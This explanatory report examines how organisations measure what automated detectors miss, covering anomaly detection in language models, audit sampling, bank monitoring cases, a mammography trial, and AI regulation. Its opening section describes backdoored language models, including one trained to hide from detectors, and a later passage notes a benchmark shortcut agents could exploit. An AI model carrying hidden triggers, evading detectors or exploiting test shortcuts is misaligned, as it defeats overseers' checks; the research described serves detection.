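Testing a detector requires models with known abnormal reasons. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that developers had trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. The detector learns from easy Alice questions only. It turns the model's internal activity on each question into a list of numbers x, estimates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scores a new question by its Mahalanobis distance:

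√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors had merely learned to recognise the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names absent from their training data. Detection improved on only one task and got much worse on many. The table gives the average AUROC for four tasks.

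| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The results for city populations are hard to interpret because the correct answers to the easy and hard questions happened to be very different. The detectors failed more clearly on sentiment, where the best detector reached only 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, even though both models had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Most detectors based on internal activity succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of up to 0.99 between their results, so running several of them would add little protection.

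Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid measuring internal activity. They start with a small trusted set of examples on which the model is known to work normally, then:

1. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters w.
2. After each change, they measure the model's loss ℓ on every trusted example z and on the output under test. The loss is a measure of how badly the changed model fits an answer.
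3. They calculate the correlation between the two series of losses, because outputs that rely on the same internal mechanism should get better or worse together.
4. They average the correlations over the trusted set and flag outputs with a low average.

The score is the average over z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)], where x is the new input and ŷ is the model's original answer.

The main tests used backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. On language models, the new method was almost perfect, while four detectors based on internal activity did poorly on the harder backdoors. The table gives AUROC for versions of Gemma 2B.

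| Trigger | Four older detectors | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A backdoor trained to hide from such detectors | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

The results on images were weaker. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence on how much it reduced successful attacks and any accuracy it lost on clean images. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had altered 5 per cent of the training images, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best older defence 0.83. At 0.1 per cent, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above doing nothing. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which nobody could do in use without knowing which inputs were attacks.

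All these anomalies were planted, and it is unknown whether harmful reasoning that arises by itself would stand out as clearly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes better ways of dividing a network into separate mechanisms as the main requirement for progress. Keenan and colleagues' method avoids that requirement but needs many runs of the model, where older detectors need one. They suggest filtering first with a detector that takes little compute and has a low threshold, then applying their own method to whatever it flags. A failure that the first detector doesn't flag would therefore never reach their method.

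The trusted set can also contain the fault. Detection declined only gradually as the share of trusted examples carrying the same backdoor rose to 5 per cent. But if a model flatters its users in most of its trusted answers, flattery is one of the usual reasons for its answers, and the detector will treat it as normal, just as the insurer's system did with the wrongly billed consultations.

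## How can anyone find out what the system lets through?

A harmful payment with an ordinary score is missing from both the analysts' queue and the bank's fraud statistics. To count such payments, the bank needs evidence that doesn't depend on the score. It can review cleared payments at random, compare two detectors, plant test cases or collect complaints, but each method misses some harmful payments.

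### Selective labels

Data are selectively labelled when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will turn up for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, so nobody can score a program that would have released some of them.

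The paper's remedy, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The program starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and selects more of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the two judges receive similar cases, the program's results can be compared with the stricter judge's. The method can test policies stricter than the lenient judge's, but not more lenient ones. A bank has the opposite limit, because analysts judge only the payments it refers. Its records show what it would lose by referring fewer payments, but not what it would gain by referring more.

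Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Suppose doctors order a biopsy only for patients whose scan looks suspicious. Every patient they diagnose with cancer will have had a suspicious scan, so the scan will seem to catch 100 per cent of cancers. A bank that calculates recall from its analysts' decisions alone will get 100 per cent for the same reason.

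*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats a case without confirmed fraud as unverified rather than honest. If a case has probability p of being fraudulent, and audits fail to record a share η of all frauds, the probability of a confirmed fraud is (1 − η)p. A confirmed rate of 1 per cent could mean that 1 per cent of cases are fraudulent and audits miss none, or that 2 per cent are fraudulent and audits miss half. The model assumes that every fraud has the same chance of going unrecorded. Management by exception breaks that assumption, because analysts are much less likely to see frauds with low scores.

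Retraining on these outcomes can make the gap permanent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. If the model wrongly rates water-damage claims as safe, nobody investigates them, so no new evidence corrects the model. In the paper's simulations, models trained this way sometimes failed to learn the true relationship between claims and fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated.

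Revelas and colleagues propose drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, so that a claim rated at 20 per cent is twenty times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 1 per cent. In simulation, this method appeared to learn the true relationship, but the simulated insurer's model already had the general form of that relationship built in. A real model may rate a new kind of fraud so low that this method almost never selects it.

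High accuracy on past labels is also weak evidence that a system lets little through. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse company data, includes a task to find thieves among 308 couriers whom a risk engine had warned but never deactivated. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra learned from earlier cases. As the task's instructions recommended, it labelled couriers as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. It reached an AUROC of 0.932 against those labels, but its output included a note that they were proxies, not independent proof of intent.

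### Random audits

A random audit avoids the problem because a payment's score doesn't affect its chance of review. Suppose the bank reviews 300 cleared payments and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all cleared payments were bad, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 1 per cent. For any large sample of n cases with no bad ones, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

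An upper bound of 1 per cent sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of cleared cases:

| Cleared cases reviewed, none bad | Upper bound on the share that is bad | Misses still possible among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every bad case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for drug trials in which no side effects were found, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the bank's reviewers recognise only seven frauds in ten, 300 reviews are equivalent to about 210, and the bound rises to 1.4 per cent.

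In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, the system flagged ten of the 20 frauds and cleared the other ten among 9,900 payments. An audit of 300 cleared payments has nearly a three in four chance of finding none of those ten. If it found none, the bank could conclude only that the system had missed at most 99 frauds and that recall was therefore at least 9 per cent, although the true figure is 50 per cent.

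If the bank had the same traffic every day and audited 300 payments daily for 100 days, it would find about 30 frauds in 30,000 reviews. It could then estimate the share of bad payments as between 0.07 and 0.14 per cent, and recall as between about 41 and 60 per cent. But at 20 euros a review, the audit would cost 6,000 euros a day, three times as much as reviewing the 100 flagged payments. Auditing 30 payments a day would be affordable, but it would take nearly three years to reach the same precision, and the kinds of fraud could change several times in that period.

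American courts use random audits to settle disputes about missing evidence. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn cooling fan in which the parties disputed whether one of them had handed over all its relevant emails. An agreed order required an "elusion test", a review of a random sample of the documents that the search terms missed or reviewers marked irrelevant. The party handing over the documents also reviews the sample, so the test is better at detecting bad search terms than that party's misjudgments about its own emails.

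### Weighted samples

A bank can find more frauds per review by sampling some scores more heavily than others. Suppose it has cleared a million payments and can review 1,000 of them. The 50,000 payments just below the threshold contain 1,000 frauds, or 2 per cent, and the other 950,000 contain very few. A simple random sample would include about 50 payments from just below the threshold, of which about one would be a fraud. If the bank instead reviews 500 payments from each group, it will find about ten frauds near the threshold, and can estimate the total there as 10/500 × 50,000, or 1,000.

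*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this approach, called stratified sampling, for estimating how many rule-breaking comments stay on a platform. People judge every sampled comment, so a poor classifier can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it.

The saving varies widely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compared methods using the same number of labels. On one task, plain stratified sampling was no better than random sampling with 100 to 600 labels. Importance sampling, which gives each case a chance of selection based on its score, cut the error to about an eighth with 100 labels. Its success depends on the scores. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) explains that standard versions treat the score as the true probability of a problem, an assumption that often fails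 for rare categories.

Weighted sampling reviews fewer of the payments that look most normal. If the bank reviews 500 of the 950,000 low-scoring payments and finds nothing, up to 5,700 of them could still be bad. A simple random sample would have included about 950 of them and reduced that limit to 3,000. Sampling near the threshold works well for counting familiar frauds that scored just below it, but is unlikely to find a new kind of failure. The bank should therefore keep part of its audit purely random.

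Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random checks to adjust the threshold itself. An AI system gives each of its decisions a confidence score. An auditor checks every decision below a threshold and a random share γ of those above it. The method tries to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a target α, so a target of 10 per cent means recall of 90 per cent. After an audit finds an error, the threshold moves by

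η(1 − π − α) / π,

where η sets the size of the steps and π is the probability that the rule would audit that decision, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it. If α is 10 per cent, γ is 5 per cent and η is 0.005, an error found in a random check raises the threshold by 0.085. An error found below the threshold lowers it by only 0.0005. The random find has a much larger effect because it stands for about 20 errors, of which nobody saw the other 19.

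Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaped errors stays within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors. The proof covers any sequence of decisions, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the auditor is always right. With the numbers above, the margin is 220/n, which is one percentage point when 22,000 errors are expected. When only 220 are expected, the margin is 100 points and the bound guarantees nothing. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and offer a different measure of error for cases where errors are rare.

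### Below-the-line testing

Banks that look for money laundering often check their thresholds by investigating cases on either side of them. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, lists this as a common method in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). Above-the-line testing shows how many useful alerts a higher threshold would lose. In below-the-line testing, investigators examine cases that fell just short of an alert to see whether a lower threshold would add useful alerts.

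The HKMA also describes a bank whose machine learning model closes low-risk alerts automatically. Staff check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage that the model closed wrongly. The HKMA doesn't give that percentage.

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, shows that below-the-line testing can work well and that a bank can easily ignore it. According to a statement of facts that its parent company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank limited its alerts to what its staff could handle. One part of its software scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer. In 2004 the bank reviewed 1,500 alerts a month from that part, and by 2009 it had cut the number to 500, although the bank was growing.

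Each month the bank also tested a few cases that fell less than 10 per cent outside the alert threshold. By October 2009 it had tested 47, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report to the authorities. That is 36 per cent, though an internal memo gave it as 26 per cent. The sample was small, but the true rate just below the threshold was probably at least 24 per cent. A few dozen reviews were enough to show this because suspicious cases were so common there. The figure counts reports of suspicion, not proven money laundering.

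In 2011 the employee who ran the tests told his superior that the rate over the past year had averaged between 30 and 80 per cent for the four alert rules tested. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but didn't have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped testing instead. The reason recorded in the official minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but in the small analysis behind this claim, fewer than half did. FinCEN (2018), the U.S. Treasury's financial crime agency, likewise found that the bank ended the tests instead of removing the limits on alerts.

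Below-the-line testing covers only a narrow band of scores. It would not have found the billing fault described earlier, where every wrong claim scored zero. It also leaves out transactions that the software never scores.

### Two detectors

If two detectors examine the same cases, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of how many problems both have missed. Suppose one finds 60 real problems, the other finds 50, and 30 are common to both:

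| | Found by the second | Missed by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first | 30 | 30 |
| Missed by the first | 20 | ? |

The first detector found 30 of the second's 50 problems, or 60 per cent. If the 60 problems it found are also 60 per cent of all problems, there are 100 in total (60 × 50 / 30). Together the detectors found 80 different problems, so both missed about 20. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 16 in either direction.

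Biologists use the same calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to estimate the number of animals in a wild population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones are in a second catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses using the estimator when two inspectors check the same goods for defects.

The calculation assumes that a problem found by one detector is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Suppose there are 100 blatant frauds and 100 subtle ones, and that each detector catches 80 per cent of the blatant frauds and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. Each finds 100 frauds, and on average 68 are common to both. The estimate is 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147, although there are 200. The bank would believe that 15 frauds had escaped both detectors, when 68 had. If there were also 500 frauds that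 neither detector could catch, the estimate would still be 147.

This kind of dependence is common. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that, in studies of disease and population, people on one list are often more likely to be on the other. Dependence can also run the other way. If one detector specialises in stolen cards and the other in hijacked accounts, few of their finds will overlap and the estimate will be too high. The counts cannot show which is happening. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) explains that a model allowing for dependence has more unknowns than there are counts to estimate them from.

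A bank therefore learns little from comparing two models trained on the same payments. Comparing a payment model with customers' complaints is more useful, because the two rely on different evidence. If the bank has reason to think its detectors tend to miss the same cases, it should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Planted cases

With planted test cases, the bank knows the right answers in advance. If it adds 50 artificial frauds to a day's payments and the system flags 45, recall on those frauds is 90 per cent. A planted case can also test the whole process, including whether the analyst recognises the fraud and whether the hold works. The bank has to keep the artificial payments out of its accounts, and out of the reference data so that they don't alter the norm.

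The result applies only to frauds that somebody thought of, and artificial cases can have telltale signs. In another *Argo-Bench* task, a simulator added fraudulent refunds to the records of 98 storefronts. The storefronts with fraud were exactly those with added refunds, which gave agents a shortcut. The researchers therefore do not treat success on this task as evidence that the same approach would catch real fraud.

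Old cases that came to light through a complaint or a police inquiry make better tests, because they are the work of real criminals. The bank can replay these cases as they looked before anyone reported them and count how many the current system flags. It must leave them out of the training data. These cases still cover only the kinds of harm that somebody eventually noticed.

### Complaints, losses and incident reports

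Some misses are discovered without an audit. A customer finds a strange payment on a statement, a shop's stock doesn't match its records, or a patient comes back with a disease that a scan missed. If customers report 40 frauds in a month and the system had already flagged 28 of them, recall is 70 per cent for frauds that customers report. To calculate this, the bank has to link each complaint to the original payment and to the score the system gave that payment at the time.

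Complaint records are incomplete because many victims don't notice the fraud or don't complain. A supplier who pads every invoice by 3 per cent may never draw a complaint, and a bank used for money laundering has no cheated customer to alert it. Complaints also arrive late, and a drop in their number may mean that there is less fraud or only that customers have given up complaining.

Outside records can show some of what the system lets through. In 2010, staff at U.S. Bank worked on a database of the subpoenas and other legal demands the bank received about its customers. They expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. Comparing those customers with past alerts could have shown how many people of interest to the police the software had missed. According to the statement of facts, their superior replied that 340 new alerts were not practical until the bank had staff to work on them, and the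 bank did not adopt the proposal then.

### The MASAI trial

The best measurement of what such a system misses comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether a computer program could decide which scans needed both radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

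Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, the program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped radiologists detect cancers in the images. It reduced their reading workload by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

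The researchers counted interval cancers to find out what each method had missed. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, after the screening found nothing. The table combines these results with the detection rates in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
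|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore showed what it was designed to show, that AI-supported reading was not more than 20 per cent worse. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc claims in its headline that it does. The lower numbers of invasive and larger interval cancers are encouraging, but the researchers report them only descriptively.

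The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74 to 78 per cent. Some of these might never have caused harm, but the European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

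Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme. They saw signs of cancer in 37 of the scans (31 per cent). The other 82 showed nothing abnormal even in hindsight, and some of those cancers may have started to grow only after the scan. The count also leaves out missed cancers that grow slowly enough to be caught at the next screening round. These flaws affect both groups in MASAI, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

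MASAI tested something safer than management by exception, because a radiologist read every scan, even those with the lowest scores. The program's scores determined only whether a second person would look. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests what could happen without that first reader. The older version in that study gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had found and 45 per cent of the interval cancers. If nobody had read the scans with lower scores, about one in eight of the cancers found at screening would have been missed at that point. At MASAI's detection rate, that would be roughly 0.8 extra misses per 1,000 women, equal to about half the trial's rate of interval cancers.

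A bank could copy MASAI's design by randomly assigning customers to two thresholds and comparing the frauds that come to light later. It would need many customers, a reliable record of later losses, and time to wait for the results. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. The trial used version 1.7 of its program, and researchers have since tested version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening but did not give it to a larger share of the interval cancers.

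## What do laws and supervisors require, and who bears the cost of being flagged?

Neither the EU's data protection law nor its AI Act requires an organisation to check a sample of the cases its system clears. Both laws mainly address the people a decision harms and whether somebody has the power to change it. Financial supervisors go into more detail about referral and monitoring, but much of what they have published is advice. People whom a system flags have to wait and explain themselves, and some lose money. Members of small groups face this more often than others.

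### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

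When a bank clears a payment without human involvement, the right to human intervention applies only if the effect is serious enough. Approving a 42-euro grocery payment hardly qualifies. Automatic approval of a loan probably does, because it creates a contract. But a borrower who got the loan has little reason to request a human review, so the right does little to bring wrongly cleared cases to light.

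In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited the argument that a referred case falls outside Article 22 because a person decides it. The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but it kept the weights secret and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

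A German court asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the CJEU held that it was. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, points to the finding that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as only preparation, and the bank generally could not explain a score it had not calculated. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

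The case concerned a score that one company passed to another. When the system and the analyst belong to the same bank, the question is whether the analyst takes a real part in the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. An analyst who releases nine in ten flagged payments is clearly not just following the score. If an analyst accepts 99 in 100 recommendations to refuse a loan, that rate alone doesn't show whether the recommendations are very good or automation bias has set in. It would be better evidence to compare the recommendations with provisional decisions that analysts enter before seeing them.

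The system holds a flagged payment before an analyst opens the file. A day's delay in paying for a television matters little, but a frozen account can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The hold itself could therefore count as an automated decision, even though a person later decides whether to release the money.

Whether a decision counts as automated also affects what the person can find out about it. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

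In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that permit more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, but keep tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether people are entitled to essential public benefits or are creditworthy. The creditworthiness category leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's payment system would not be high-risk on that ground.

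The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. For the uses that the Act lists, such as credit and benefits, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | What it concerns |
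|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The provider, which develops the system | Design it so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system | Individual cases and the system |
| Article 14(5) | Users of remote biometric identification | Have two people confirm a match before acting on it, with some exceptions | Individual cases |
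| Article 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Give oversight to people with the training, authority and support they need; monitor the system; suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk; keep logs for at least six months; tell people that it helps decide about them | Individual cases and the system |
| Article 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use | The system |

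None of these provisions mentions reviewing cleared cases. Only the rule on biometric identification requires a human to check every output of a certain kind, and it applies just to matches, so nobody has to look at the picture if a camera system fails to recognise a wanted person.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring a random audit, because a provider cannot measure performance properly without knowing what the system misses. But the provider has considerable freedom to choose its data. If deployers send it only their analysts' decisions on flagged cases, recall will appear to be 100 per cent, as it did for the scans that led to biopsies. Article 14 also gives deployers a good reason to show overseers some cleared cases, although the Act does not spell this out. Overseers who are meant to detect unexpected behaviour can hardly notice that the system has begun to clear the wrong cases if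 they see only flagged ones.

Under Article 26, banks and other financial institutions count as meeting the duty to monitor if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. How they must monitor therefore depends largely on what their supervisors expect.

### The British and Singaporean supervisors

On 19 October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. It proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The examples cover both tools that only support staff decisions and tools that act alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that firms the FCA considers safe have clearly defined triggers for escalating a matter to a person.

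The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser. It also describes firms that did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed, and others that put AI tools into use before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems arose, staff had no clear way to raise them.

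Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that adding a human reviewer does not automatically reduce risk, and can give a firm false comfort while the faults in the model remain. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that a firm that relies on people to catch bad results should consider whether to change the model or how it uses it. In management by exception, a bank whose analysts correct the same mistake every day should therefore repair the system instead of hiring more analysts. The FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have the authority to intervene.

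The law firms' accounts of the publication describe poor oversight, such as review that has become a box-ticking exercise, but they don't describe a test that would expose it. A firm could test for this by planting known errors among the cases its reviewers see. The FCA has also said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses, though such reports can cover only the problems that somebody noticed.

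The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, has taken a more formal approach. It proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026 and that it covers all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), which describes the draft, lists human oversight and testing among these controls and stresses that institutions should apply them in proportion to the risk.

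In July 2026 MAS also published a framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. It is meant for AI agents that can start payments, place trades or approve credit. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes four components: a check of the agent's identity and permissions, a store of the rules that apply to it, an engine that compares each proposed action with those rules, and a log of every decision. The framework provides for four outcomes, including running the action automatically, letting it go ahead with a flag for review, and pausing it.

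If a payment is flagged but not paused, the money may have left by the time a person looks, so the review can lead to a correction but cannot prevent the loss. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the framework, SAFR, is a response to agents that work too fast for people to intervene. SAFR's log includes the actions that ran automatically, so a bank could draw a random sample from it. But SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

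Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should collect evidence on whether human checkpoints work. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, he suggests recording where human intervention catches serious problems, where it changes the proposed action, and where it only adds delay. He cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. MongoDB sells software for such systems, so Pan has an interest in cheaper oversight, but the records could equally show that a bank needs more reviewers.

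### The American guidance on models

For 15 years, American banks managed their models under a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced that letter and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

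Its advice on monitoring fits a learned norm well. Banks should check whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change, and should compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They should also arrange "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed.

Selective labels complicate the comparison with actual outcomes. The regulators let the bank choose the method and do not ask it to obtain the missing outcomes through random audits. They also do not specify when a case should go to a person or how to measure that person's accuracy.

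The guidance also covers only models, which it defines as methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. This leaves out fixed rules that have no such basis. TD Bank's scenarios were fixed rules, so a bank might conclude that a similar system falls outside the guidance. The regulators also excluded generative AI and AI agents because they consider them new and fast-changing, but they expect banks to work out suitable controls for themselves. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on both.

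Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. TD Bank's prosecution, for example, rested on duties in the laws against money laundering.

### Why small groups are flagged more often

A normal range learned from everyone mostly describes the majority. Suppose 10,000 families claim a childcare benefit, and 500 of them are shift workers who need more hours of care. Weekly hours are normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5 hours. Across all the families, the average is 20.5 hours and the standard deviation is 5.45. If the limits are set three standard deviations from the average, the system flags any family that claims less than 4.1 or more than 36.9 hours.

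| | Other families | Shift workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 9,500 | 500 |
| Average hours a week | 20 | 30 |
| Families flagged | 11 | 42 |
| Share flagged | 0.1% | 8.5% |

Shift workers are 5 per cent of the families but receive about four-fifths of the flags. If 1 per cent of claims are wrong in both groups, regardless of hours, then only 1 per cent of the flagged claims are wrong. In that case, the system picks out people with unusual working hours but is no better than chance at finding wrong claims. Since shift workers' hours tend to stay long, it will flag many of the same families again next year.

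A separate normal range for shift workers would be 15 to 45 hours and would flag one or two of the 500. Setting separate ranges requires knowing who belongs to each group, which is simple for shift workers but legally sensitive for ethnicity or religion. It also fails for very small groups, such as the 12 families in a town who run a fishing boat.

Systems that learn from past investigations can produce unequal flagging in another way. Suppose officials investigated 5 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, chosen at random, and 1 per cent of each group were committing fraud. The records would contain four times as many frauds per person in the second group. A model trained on those records would treat membership of that group as a warning sign, and the investigations it prompted would seem to confirm that the group was riskier.

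Authorities often reply that a group with more flags simply has more fraud. This can be true, and it would not remove the burden on honest members of the group. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how the measures are connected. If b is the base rate in a group, P the precision and R the recall, the share of honest people whom the system flags is

F = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − P) / P) × R.

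Suppose a system has precision of 20 per cent and recall of 50 per cent in each of two groups. If 1 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second are committing fraud, the system flags about 2 per cent of honest people in the first group and about 4 per cent in the second. While fraud rates differ, an authority cannot equalise precision, recall and the share of honest people flagged unless its system makes no mistakes, so it has to choose which inequality to accept. It needs random audits in each group to learn the fraud rates.

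### The cost to the person flagged

The cost rule given earlier compares the loss that a review prevents, L, with the cost of the review to the organisation, c. It leaves out the harm that the review does to an honest person, h. Since a flagged case is honest with probability 1 − p, including this harm changes the rule to

p × L > c + (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > (c + h) / (L + h).

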